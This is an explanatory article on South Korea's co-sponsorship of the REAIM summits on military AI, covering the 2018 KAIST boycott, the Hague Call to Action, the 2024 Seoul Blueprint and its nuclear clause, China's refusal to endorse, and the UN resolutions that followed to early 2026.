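# South Korea's Foreign Ministry and the 2024 REAIM Summit on military AI

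## How South Korea came to co-sponsor talks on military AI, 2018 to August 2024

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of intergovernmental summits on how armed forces should use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea's foreign and defence ministries hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each summit has produced a text that governments can endorse to declare political support, without taking on any legal duty.

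"AI in the military domain" covers any military use of AI, not only weapons. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, Afina's report for UNIDIR (the UN's disarmament research institute), lists software that sifts surveillance data, recognises targets or advises commanders, along with electronic and cyber warfare, drone swarms, training simulations, predictive maintenance, ammunition storage and personnel management.

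Until then, diplomats had mostly argued about one item on that list, lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed LAWS for more than a decade in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. The talks run by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The CCW's expert group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. It has still not agreed on a definition of LAWS, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) explain in their review of the 2025 sessions in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

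The Dutch government wanted a forum that covered more than LAWS, included companies and researchers, and gave states new momentum on common norms, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Scope mattered because the Geneva mandate covers only LAWS, which excludes programs that propose targets for an officer to approve. Yet these decision-support systems have drawn attention since 2023, and *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) adds that reports of AI use in Gaza and Ukraine made the issue urgent.

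### The KAIST boycott of 2018

Five years before the Hague summit, a South Korean university was at the centre of a dispute over autonomous weapons. On 20 February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), the country's leading research university, opened a research centre on defence and AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times reported that the centre would join "the global competition to develop autonomous arms". According to other local reports, which Fortune (2018) summarised, AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters were expected by the end of that year.

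Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, organised a response, *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (Walsh, Williams et al., 2018). Its signatories declared that they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its research until its president assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". More than 50 researchers from 30 countries signed, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and none gave a South Korean affiliation. They feared that KAIST would speed up an arms race, and that despots and terrorists would use the resulting weapons on civilians. Hanwha's involvement added to the worry, because the company made cluster munitions, which are banned by an international convention that South Korea has not joined, and Norway had excluded it from its state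 pension fund.

KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, answered that the university had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots", in a statement reproduced in Conn's *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (2018). Shin also promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh was not satisfied at first. He had been told that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine, and he said that KAIST had left "some questions unanswered", according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*. By 9 April, five days after the letter became public, the signatories had accepted Shin's assurances and called off the boycott, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean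 university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

The researchers got the promise they had asked for, but they had to trust that it would be kept, because neither side announced any outside check on the centre's work. The promise also relied on the phrase "meaningful human control", and states meeting in Geneva have not agreed on what that means. There is no evidence that the episode led to South Korea's later diplomacy.

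### The Hague summit and its Call to Action

In 2021 a motion in the Dutch parliament called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traced the first summit to that motion. The summit covered all military AI, not only autonomous weapons, and no treaty was under negotiation. Dutch diplomats presented a roadmap at the UN General Assembly in 2022 and then consulted states region by region. About 2,000 people came to The Hague for the summit on 15 and 16 February 2023. Most of the programme consisted of public panels, and on the second day representatives of 80 states met behind closed doors.

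South Korea had a smaller role than the Netherlands in the first summit. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) named its own foreign and defence ministries as the organisers and South Korea as co-host, and credited Seoul with encouraging other countries to contribute. South Korea's foreign minister, Park Jin, spoke at the close and announced that his country would host the second summit. Kang (2023) reported the announcement in The Korea Times, in *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain*.

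The summit's outcome document, the Call to Action, has 25 points in the version published by REAIM (2023). The first sixteen mostly record shared views. Endorsers undertake to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when using military AI, and they stress safeguards, human oversight and training for operators. Point 8 describes a dilemma for armed forces, since adopting AI late may bring a military disadvantage, while adopting it early without enough testing may cause inadvertent harm. The remaining nine points are the call itself, inviting states to write national strategies and share good practice, universities and think tanks to do research, and companies to disclose their policies as far as national security and commercial secrecy allow. The word "weapon" does not appear in the text, which is striking given the motion behind the summit.

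Published accounts disagree on who endorsed it. The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, including China, the United States and South Korea. Hoekstra (2023), the Dutch foreign minister, put the number at more than 60 countries in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*. Reuters used that figure in the report that the South China Morning Post ran as *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Russia is not on the list, and accounts that count it among the endorsers are wrong. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. India, Brazil and South Africa attended without endorsing, and Israel opted out, as Ynetnews (2023) reported.

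It is easy to read too much into China's endorsement. The Call to Action was so general that it committed states to little, and Chinese representatives recommended at the same summit that states work through the UN. Just Security called the text "relatively unspecific" about concrete measures, though it saw political value in uniting so many states behind the subject. The Stop Killer Robots coalition was harsher, calling the commitments weak. Stuart Russell, who had signed the KAIST letter, questioned in The Hague whether "responsible AI" could prevent unethical military uses at all. For states that wanted a ban on LAWS, it was also unclear whether a wider and looser agenda would help their cause or draw attention from it. Austria, which later sponsored UN resolutions on LAWS, did not endorse the Call to Action.

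At the Hague summit, Hoekstra also announced an expert body, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). Its task was to clarify what "AI in the military domain" means, how armed forces and companies can develop and deploy it responsibly, and what governance would require. The Dutch government gave it a two-year mandate, and it reported in September 2025.

### The US Political Declaration

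The United States launched its own text at the Hague summit, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Neither text refers to the other, and the two differ in most respects.

| | Call to Action (REAIM) | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Netherlands, with South Korea as co-host | United States |
| Kind of text | Non-binding; 25 points | Non-binding; ten measures and six commitments on follow-up |
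| Who may join | States, companies, universities and any other "stakeholders" | States |
| Content | General principles; invitations to study, train and exchange practice | Instructions for armed forces, such as legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing across a system's life, and the means to switch off a system that misbehaves |
| Follow-up | Further summits; the Global Commission | Meetings of endorsing states; three working groups |

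The ten measures are a revision of the February 2023 version, which had twelve guidelines and attracted few endorsements. Some governments held back because they thought that the guideline on AI in nuclear command and control legitimised nuclear weapons, as Palayer and Bruun explain. Washington dropped the passage and relaunched the declaration in November 2023, but the nuclear question came up again at the Seoul summit. After the relaunch, the number of endorsing states rose to 47, as Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, and to 58 by the end of 2024.

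For a time this was the more practical of the two efforts. In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The endorsing states planned working groups on assurance (testing and safeguards), accountability (training and documentation) and oversight (legal review and the role of senior officials), chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The process stopped in 2025, after the US administration changed, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, and Just Security still described it as suspended in mid-2026.

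Park had praised the American declaration in The Hague, so Seoul evidently did not see it as a rival. The declaration's suspension left REAIM as the only obvious initiative outside the UN to take over the exchange of working methods between armed forces, which the American groups had begun to organise.

### Why Seoul wanted to host

Park gave the fullest statement of South Korea's motives in the speech in which he offered to host, *Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin* (Park, 2023). He called South Korea "a leading Asian nation in AI development" and said that the subject mattered all the more to a country facing North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. He did not explain how a voluntary text would help against North Korea, which was not among the endorsers. He was more concrete about why agreement would be hard. He said that military AI is "invisible software", unlike the hardware that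 earlier arms control dealt with, and that countries that do not yet have the technology will resist controls that might stop them from developing it, because it also matters to their civilian economies.

Park also tied the offer to the wider aim of President Yoon Suk-yeol's government to establish a "digital order" promoting freedom, solidarity and human rights. Yoon's overall foreign policy was called the "global pivotal state", the idea that South Korea should help shape international rules and take on problems well beyond the Korean peninsula. In a speech on relations with Africa, reported by djournal.co.kr, Park described the country as a "global hub" contributing to freedom, peace and prosperity, apparently the same slogan in another translation. A June 2024 Foreign Ministry release, distributed by Publicnow (2024), presented the Hague summit as part of South Korea's effort "as a Global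 Pivotal State" to establish norms for responsible AI. Park said the ministry would build on its experience of hosting the Nuclear Security Summit and the Conference on Cyberspace.

REAIM was one of two AI summits held in Seoul in 2024, and their similar names make them easy to confuse. The other, the AI Seoul Summit, dealt with civilian AI. South Korea and the United Kingdom held it on 21 and 22 May as the successor to the AI Safety Summit that Britain had hosted in November 2023. Ministers from 27 states and the European Union adopted a statement on safety, innovation and inclusivity, and 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to manage the risks of their most advanced models. The Foreign Ministry kept REAIM separate from the May summit. Its releases of June and August 2024 trace the September summit back to The Hague and do not mention the May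 meeting. China had joined the British declaration of 2023 but did not join the ministerial statement in Seoul, for reasons that Palayer and Bruun call unclear. Four months later it also declined to endorse the REAIM text, although it had endorsed the one in The Hague.

### Preparing the second summit

The ministry prepared much as the Dutch had, by consulting states region by region, with the Netherlands as its partner. The first meeting took place in Singapore on 26 and 27 February 2024. Officials from twelve countries joined the three hosts. The ministry's *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024) lists China, India and Pakistan among the participants. Youn Jong Kwon, the ministry's director-general for nonproliferation and nuclear affairs, opened the meeting by calling for norms that would balance the benefits of military AI against its risks.

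Four more consultations followed: in Istanbul in May for south-east Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia; online on 30 May for Europe and North America; in Nairobi in early June for Africa; and in Santiago on 13 and 14 June for Latin America and the Caribbean. Before each of the four in-person meetings, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation, ran a one-day forecasting exercise. Participants worked through situations such as buying a surveillance system from abroad or making a military decision with little time and high tension.

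UNIDIR's Afina attended all five and found that states broadly shared a list of risks but ranked them differently. Some Asian governments worried most about malicious actors getting the technology, others about humanitarian harm, and others about nuclear and regional stability. Some African states wanted to prioritise AI in nuclear command systems, while others thought it less relevant to their continent. Latin American governments mainly feared that armed groups and criminal organisations would acquire AI, and also raised human rights and economic development. The Santiago meeting therefore widened its subject to include policing, border security and organised crime.

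Afina thinks such differences need not fragment international policy if governments coordinate and understand one another's reasons. That may be somewhat hopeful, and South Korea and the Netherlands both help to fund the UNIDIR programme that produced the report. The consultations also revealed harder problems. They produced no consensus on what "responsible" means, and the regions disagreed about the "desired endgame" of the talks. A summit text acceptable to most of them would have to leave both questions largely open.

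A Preparatory Team in Seoul under Ambassador Lee Won Ik handled the summit. On 1 August the team briefed diplomats from around 90 countries on the programme, logistics and planned outcomes, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea* (2024). The team planned two days of open sessions, with a ministerial round table on the second day. The sessions were to cover AI's implications for peace and security, its responsible use in practice, and its future governance.

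At that briefing the ministry named only the Netherlands and Singapore as co-hosts. By 6 September, when *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2024) described the coming meeting, Kenya and the United Kingdom had joined them. The wider group of hosts included an African country and a second Asian one, whereas Just Security judged the Hague meeting to have been largely a project of Western states and their partners. Kenya is not on the Dutch list of those that endorsed the Call to Action in February 2023.

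## The Seoul summit and its Blueprint for Action, September 2024

South Korea's foreign and defence ministries jointly organised the second summit, held at the Lotte Hotel in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. The Foreign Ministry counted 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald report. About 1,000 of the participants were government officials, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024).

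Three plenary panels covered AI's effects on international peace, its responsible use and its future governance, and 62 organisations contributed to 47 breakout sessions. On the second day Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul chaired a ministerial round table, where representatives of more than 90 states set out their national views, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Defence Minister Kim Yong-hyun gave the keynote there. In his welcoming remarks the day before, Kim had called military AI a "double-edged sword" that improves operations but can do serious harm if armed forces misuse it.

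South Korean companies exhibited their products in the hotel lobby. The shipbuilder HD Hyundai brought a model of Tenebris, a 17-metre unmanned reconnaissance vessel it was developing with the American software company Palantir. Korea Aerospace Industries and the state's Agency for Defense Development presented unmanned combat systems for air and land, according to The Korea Times' *HD Hyundai showcases USV technology at REAIM Summit* (2024). The Foreign Ministry said the exhibition helped the companies understand responsible development and promote their products to foreign visitors.

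That second purpose drew criticism. Before the summit, the Stop Killer Robots coalition objected in *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) that the summit would put forward the views of firms with an interest in spreading military AI. Alexi Drew, a technology adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, noted that experts were talking about governance taking years while companies just outside the doors were "actively selling the very systems" at issue. Brianna Rosen, who chaired a panel in Seoul, reports the remark in Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024).

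Speakers argued that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza made the subject urgent. General Lee Young-soo, chief of staff of the South Korean air force, said that AI had already transformed the battlefield in both wars and that the change would speed up, according to The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024). Other officials cited Ukraine's AI-enabled drones. Cho (2024), in *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, mentioned recent "acts of aggression" against the international order but named no country. Stop Killer Robots wanted governments to say whether Israel's reported use of software to suggest human targets in Gaza was acceptable. Chinese representatives expressed concern about Israel's use of AI there, but privately, in a breakout session that Rosen attended. The summit's outcome document mentions neither war.

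### What the Blueprint says

The REAIM Summit's *REAIM Blueprint for Action* (2024) has 20 paragraphs in three parts, which match the three plenaries. In most paragraphs, endorsers "affirm", "recognize" or "stress" something. They "commit" to something in only three paragraphs (10, 16 and 20).

Paragraphs 1 to 6 deal with peace and security. Endorsers affirm that military AI should not undermine international stability. They recognise possible benefits, such as greater precision that could help protect civilians, and better monitoring of arms control agreements. They also recognise risks, including design flaws, biased data, misuse, arms races, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. Paragraph 4 lists five uses that may deserve particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Paragraph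 5 covers weapons of mass destruction. Paragraph 6 calls for measures to keep harmful military capabilities from "irresponsible actors", without cutting countries off from civilian AI, a concern that Park Jin had raised in The Hague.

The second part, paragraphs 7 to 12, is about responsible use. It affirms that international law applies and stresses the importance of national strategies and rules. Paragraph 9 lists six principles, including that humans remain accountable and can never pass responsibility to a machine, that safeguards should reduce malfunctions and bias, and that personnel should be able to understand and trace what a system produces.

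In paragraph 10, endorsers commit to further discussions on developing measures such as rigorous testing, national oversight, continuous monitoring and training, but they do not commit to carrying out any of them. They also encourage states to develop legal reviews and confidence-building measures (paragraph 11) and state that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation (paragraph 12).

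The last part, paragraphs 13 to 20, covers future governance. Endorsers commit to cooperating on capacity-building, so that countries with less expertise can take part, and to continuing global and regional dialogue. They also agree that states need further talks on how to collect, store, exchange and delete military data. Paragraph 19 lists other initiatives, including the US Political Declaration and the Geneva talks on LAWS, and says they should complement one another. The final paragraph calls responsible military AI "a task of generations".

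The text prohibits no weapon or use of AI, sets no deadlines, and creates no means of checking what endorsers do. It uses the word "verification" only for technical testing of AI systems or for the help that AI could give in monitoring other agreements. Vestner and Cleobury noted before the summit that the draft did not call for negotiations on regulation either.

The Blueprint is still more specific than the Call to Action, which did not mention weapons. It names weapons and four other high-impact uses, and adds passages on weapons of mass destruction and nuclear decisions. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, went further in a Reuters interview, which Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. He said the new text set out what kind of risk assessments states should make and how they could take confidence-building measures. This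 is an overstatement, since the Blueprint describes no particular risk assessment and names no confidence-building measure. South Korean officials were more modest, saying that it covered much of the same ground as existing texts such as the US declaration, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024).

### The nuclear clause

The Blueprint's best-known passage, in paragraph 5, calls it "especially crucial" to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". It adds that this does not prejudice "the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which seems to be a response to the governments that had objected to the nuclear guideline in the first US declaration.

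The word "informing" extends the clause well beyond the launch order. Suppose a president orders a nuclear strike because an automated system has reported incoming missiles, and no one has checked the report. This would satisfy a rule that covered only the order, because a human gave it, but it would not satisfy the Blueprint's wording, because the warning was critical to informing the decision. On a natural reading, the clause also covers intelligence assessments and software that ranks a leader's options. "Executing" covers steps after the decision, such as passing the order to the forces that carry it out.

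The practical reach of the clause on human control depends on terms that the text does not define. It does not say which actions are "critical", so each nuclear-armed state can decide for itself whether a program that filters radar data counts. It also does not say how much control is enough. An officer with one minute to approve a machine's assessment is involved, but may not be in control in any useful sense. The clause does not keep AI out of early-warning or command systems, and endorsers stress that human control is crucial but do not commit to maintaining it.

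Press reports made the passage sound stricter. *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), an AFP report that Fortune published, leaves the words "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" out of its quotation, so the passage appears to cover every action concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The headline also refers to a "ban", which is not in the Blueprint.

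### Who endorsed and who declined

The Foreign Ministry counted 61 endorsing states, but its outcome statement does not list them. Daum named nine of them: South Korea, the United States, Japan and Pakistan, along with five European countries (Britain, France, Ukraine, Switzerland and Sweden). Canada and Germany also endorsed the Blueprint. Despite the ministry's consultation in Singapore, only three South-east Asian states (Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines) had endorsed it by January 2025, according to *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), published by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies.

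The exact number of governments that attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint is uncertain. Reuters reported "roughly 30", but if 96 countries attended and 61 endorsed, 35 did not. The most likely explanation is that the 96 includes countries represented only by academics or companies. The ministry counted "over 90" governments at the round table, and subtracting 61 from slightly more than 90 gives about 30. However, an early Reuters report said that all 96 countries had sent government representatives.

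The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. AFP, DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) and The Korea Times all reported this, and The Korea Times noted that it was the second summit in a row to leave Russia out. The Japan Times nevertheless listed Russia with China and Israel as participating countries that had refused to back the text. Rosen's comment in Just Security's *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024) that Russia "did not endorse" the Blueprint is true but could also wrongly suggest that Russia took part.

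India and Israel attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). The organisers had hoped to win over India, which had also withheld its endorsement in The Hague. The Blueprint's nuclear clause therefore has the support of four nuclear-armed states (the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan). China, India and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, attended but did not endorse it.

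### China's refusal

China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint drew the most attention because it had endorsed the Call to Action. The decision is puzzling because Vestner and Cleobury reported just before the summit that China was one of 35 countries that had negotiated and agreed on the Blueprint in advance. Either the Chinese government changed its mind late, or its negotiators had accepted a draft that it was not prepared to endorse.

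Chinese officials gave no explicit reason at the time, and the Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately reply to AFP. The day after the summit, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning took a question about it (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). Mao listed the principles the delegation had presented, but did not mention the Blueprint. The principles were prudence and responsibility, developing AI for good, a people-centred approach, "agile governance" and multilateralism.

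Ma Shengkun, who led the Chinese delegation, told the summit that major powers should respect other countries' security concerns, avoid miscalculation and prevent an arms race. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reported his remarks and accused Reuters of having "hyped" China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint, but did not explain the refusal.

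Little of this conflicts with the Blueprint, which also warns of arms races and miscalculation. The closest thing to an official reason for not endorsing it is the reference to multilateralism, since China generally prefers frameworks led by the UN. China repeated that principle in a later submission to the UN on military AI, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, and urged major powers not to use AI to pursue absolute military advantage. But China had taken much the same position in The Hague and still endorsed the text there.

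Analysts offered their own guesses about China's motives. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reported that some observers suspected China wanted to compete with the United States in military AI without restrictions, particularly while American export controls limited its access to advanced chips. An analyst at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox News that China is wary of any agreement it has not helped shape. Neither guess is convincing on its own. The Blueprint is not binding and the United States accepted the same terms, so it could hardly slow China's military programmes. The second guess fits badly with reports that China helped draft the document. Two additions since The Hague, the nuclear clause and the reference to the US Political Declaration, may have mattered, but no Chinese official is on record as objecting to either.

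China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint was not necessarily a rejection of human control over nuclear weapons, because the document has 20 paragraphs and no procedure for endorsing only some of them. Headlines such as AFP's nonetheless treated it as one. There was separate evidence of Chinese reluctance on this point. The White House had earlier disclosed that China would not commit to reserving nuclear decisions for humans, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024), although China had also signalled at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control. Two months after the Seoul summit, the Chinese and American leaders publicly agreed that humans should make decisions on using nuclear weapons.

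China took part in the process. According to CISS (2024), the Foreign Ministry invited Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which brought Chinese experts to Seoul and ran a breakout session on AI security. The speakers included people from UNIDIR and the American AI company Anthropic.

### Criticism of the outcome

A state that endorses the Blueprint and then ignores it faces no penalty, as AFP pointed out. Stop Killer Robots had argued beforehand that only legally binding prohibitions and regulations would be adequate. The organisers did not really dispute this weakness. Brekelmans said that the summit would "never have the whole world on board" and called the question of states that do not comply "a complicated dilemma". In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), Cho described the Blueprint as a foundation and "just the beginning". Some endorsers also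 wanted more than the Blueprint offered. According to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *PH Renews Commitment to Promoting Rules-based Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Philippine delegate, Charles Jose, told the round table that voluntary guidelines should not impede binding rules.

The Blueprint also doesn't mention money, and neither does Cho's closing speech. Manoj Harjani, writing for RSIS, argued that the Blueprint could not advance governance unless countries paid for its implementation. Few states, for example, have the capacity to carry out legal reviews of new weapons, and general-purpose software is harder to assess than a missile. Harjani proposed working groups, each led by one of the five co-hosts, and more funding for the Global Commission. Cho had said in Seoul that the focus would now be on "translating principles into concrete actions", and he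 looked to the commission's recommendations the following year. According to Vestner and Cleobury, the Blueprint was meant to lead to a "Plan for Action" in 2025.

Others objected to the wording. Paragraph 9 says that states need to maintain "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force, but it does not say what would be appropriate for, for example, an officer who approves targets that a program has proposed. On the Just Security podcast, Rosen called the principles "quite banal". About 30 governments declined to endorse even these, which suggested to Rosen that democracies and authoritarian states understand "responsible AI" differently. This explains China's refusal better than that of India or Israel, which are both democracies.

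The organisers' case for loose wording is in the text. The Blueprint recognises in paragraph 14 that states have different security concerns and have adopted AI to different degrees, and calls in paragraph 18 for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach". Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, who was not an organiser, made a similar argument to Reuters. He called the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" and warned that going "too fast, too soon" would drive many countries away. The loose wording did not keep China's support, which weakens the argument.

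Campaigners against autonomous weapons got very little. In the opening speech, Cho had listed measures to discuss, including mechanisms to stop such weapons from making life-and-death decisions "without appropriate human oversight". The Blueprint contains no specific provision of this kind. It mentions AI-enabled weapons once, as a use that may deserve attention, and refers to LAWS only when listing the work of other forums. The organisers' answer, also in the text, is that REAIM should complement those forums without prejudging their discussions. According to Rosen, many participants also felt that LAWS had dominated the debate for too long, at the expense of decision-support systems and the risk of escalation between major powers. That is a fair reason to discuss more than LAWS, but it does not explain why a text with a clause on nuclear weapons could not also have one on autonomous weapons.

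## From Seoul to the United Nations and A Coruña, October 2024 to December 2026

While preparing the Seoul summit, South Korea was working with the Netherlands on a resolution for the UN General Assembly. Like the Blueprint, such a resolution is not binding, but every UN member can vote on it, including Russia, which the REAIM organisers do not invite. The two governments took their draft to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security and votes on drafts before the full Assembly does.

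The committee approved it on 6 November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against. The United States voted in favour, and China neither opposed the draft nor abstained. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 later that year.

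The resolution was the UN's first on AI in the military domain, as South Korea's Foreign Ministry noted in *ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain Adopted* (2024). Two resolutions earlier that year, one from the United States and one from China, had dealt with civilian AI. Much of the resolution resembled the Blueprint. It affirmed that international law applies, called for narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, and warned of arms races, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. Its only practical step was to ask the Secretary-General for a report on the views of states and others. The report appeared in June 2025.

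### A change of government in Seoul

By then South Korea had a new president. Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in December 2024, parliament impeached him, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. Lee Jae-myung, from the main opposition party, won the election in June.

None of this changed the diplomacy on military AI much. In May, while the country had only an acting president, the Foreign Ministry hosted about 40 officials from 12 countries for another regional consultation, according to its *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025). The new government then sponsored the UN resolution again. The ministry made the same claim to leadership in AI in 2024 and 2025, and the most visible change was in its slogans. Its announcement of the 2024 vote called the country a "Global Pivotal State", Yoon's phrase, while its 2025 statement, carried in Kayla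 Lee's *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee*, used "responsible global power".

President Lee also took the subject to the UN Security Council, where he chaired an open debate on AI and international peace and security on 24 September 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". The debate drew high-level attention, but the Council was unlikely to adopt new rules because Russia and the United States can both veto its decisions. Both countries voted against South Korea's resolution six weeks later.

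### The 2025 resolution and the American reversal

The second resolution had 64 co-sponsors. Sources differ slightly on the First Committee's vote on 6 November 2025. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) gives 166 in favour, 5 against and 5 abstentions, while Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives 163 in favour, with the same numbers against and abstaining. The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 in December, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. China voted in favour. The votes against came from Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

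The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, but its delegation now argued that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. Klare connects this to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. The resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 and a summary of them by the UN's disarmament office, which was far from centralised control. The American objection makes more sense as a refusal to let the UN take even a first step towards such control.

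The United States, Israel, Iran and Russia had requested recorded votes, and the committee voted separately on 14 of the text's paragraphs. It kept all 14, each with at least 143 votes in favor.

### Nuclear weapons after the Blueprint

The Blueprint's clause on human control over nuclear weapons gained some support from outside REAIM in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This brought China close to a position it had declined to endorse in Seoul two months before. The Lima statement was narrower than the Blueprint's clause because it covered only the decision and not the steps that inform it.

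A year later the Assembly adopted a separate resolution, 80/23, on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine votes against came from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

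RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) points out that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, which means that China, India and Pakistan abstained. None of the four nuclear-armed states that had endorsed the Blueprint supported the resolution, and three voted against it. They had not necessarily changed their minds about human control. The Blueprint called such control "especially crucial", but the resolution demanded it, tied it to the elimination of nuclear weapons and applied it to whole command systems. Still, the votes suggest that these governments accepted the principle in Seoul partly because the wording committed them to so little.

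South Korea was not among the nine opponents, but that does not show whether it voted in favour, abstained or did not vote. A vote in favour would have matched the clause agreed at its own summit but put it at odds with the United States, whose nuclear weapons are part of South Korea's defence against North Korea.

### The Global Commission's report

The Global Commission, REAIM's expert body, published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. RSIS lists its five core recommendations:

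1. Anchor the development and use of military AI in ethical principles and international law.
2. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life cycle.
3. Conclude a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
4. Establish a permanent mechanism for dialogue.
5. Create a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help countries build capacity.

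RSIS judges that the third REAIM summit took up only the first two of the five recommendations. These were also the easiest, since endorsers of the Blueprint had already accepted both in general terms. The other three would have required a treaty or new institutions, and RSIS thinks governments were wary of the cost of new bodies. RSIS is a little strict about the fifth recommendation, because the summit's text does encourage regional centres of excellence, "knowledge-sharing hubs" and directories of contacts, though not a central network.

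### The third summit, in A Coruña

Spain had planned the summit for 11 and 12 September 2025 but held it on 4 and 5 February 2026. RSIS argues that governments lost some momentum in the meantime, as US relations with China and Europe worsened.

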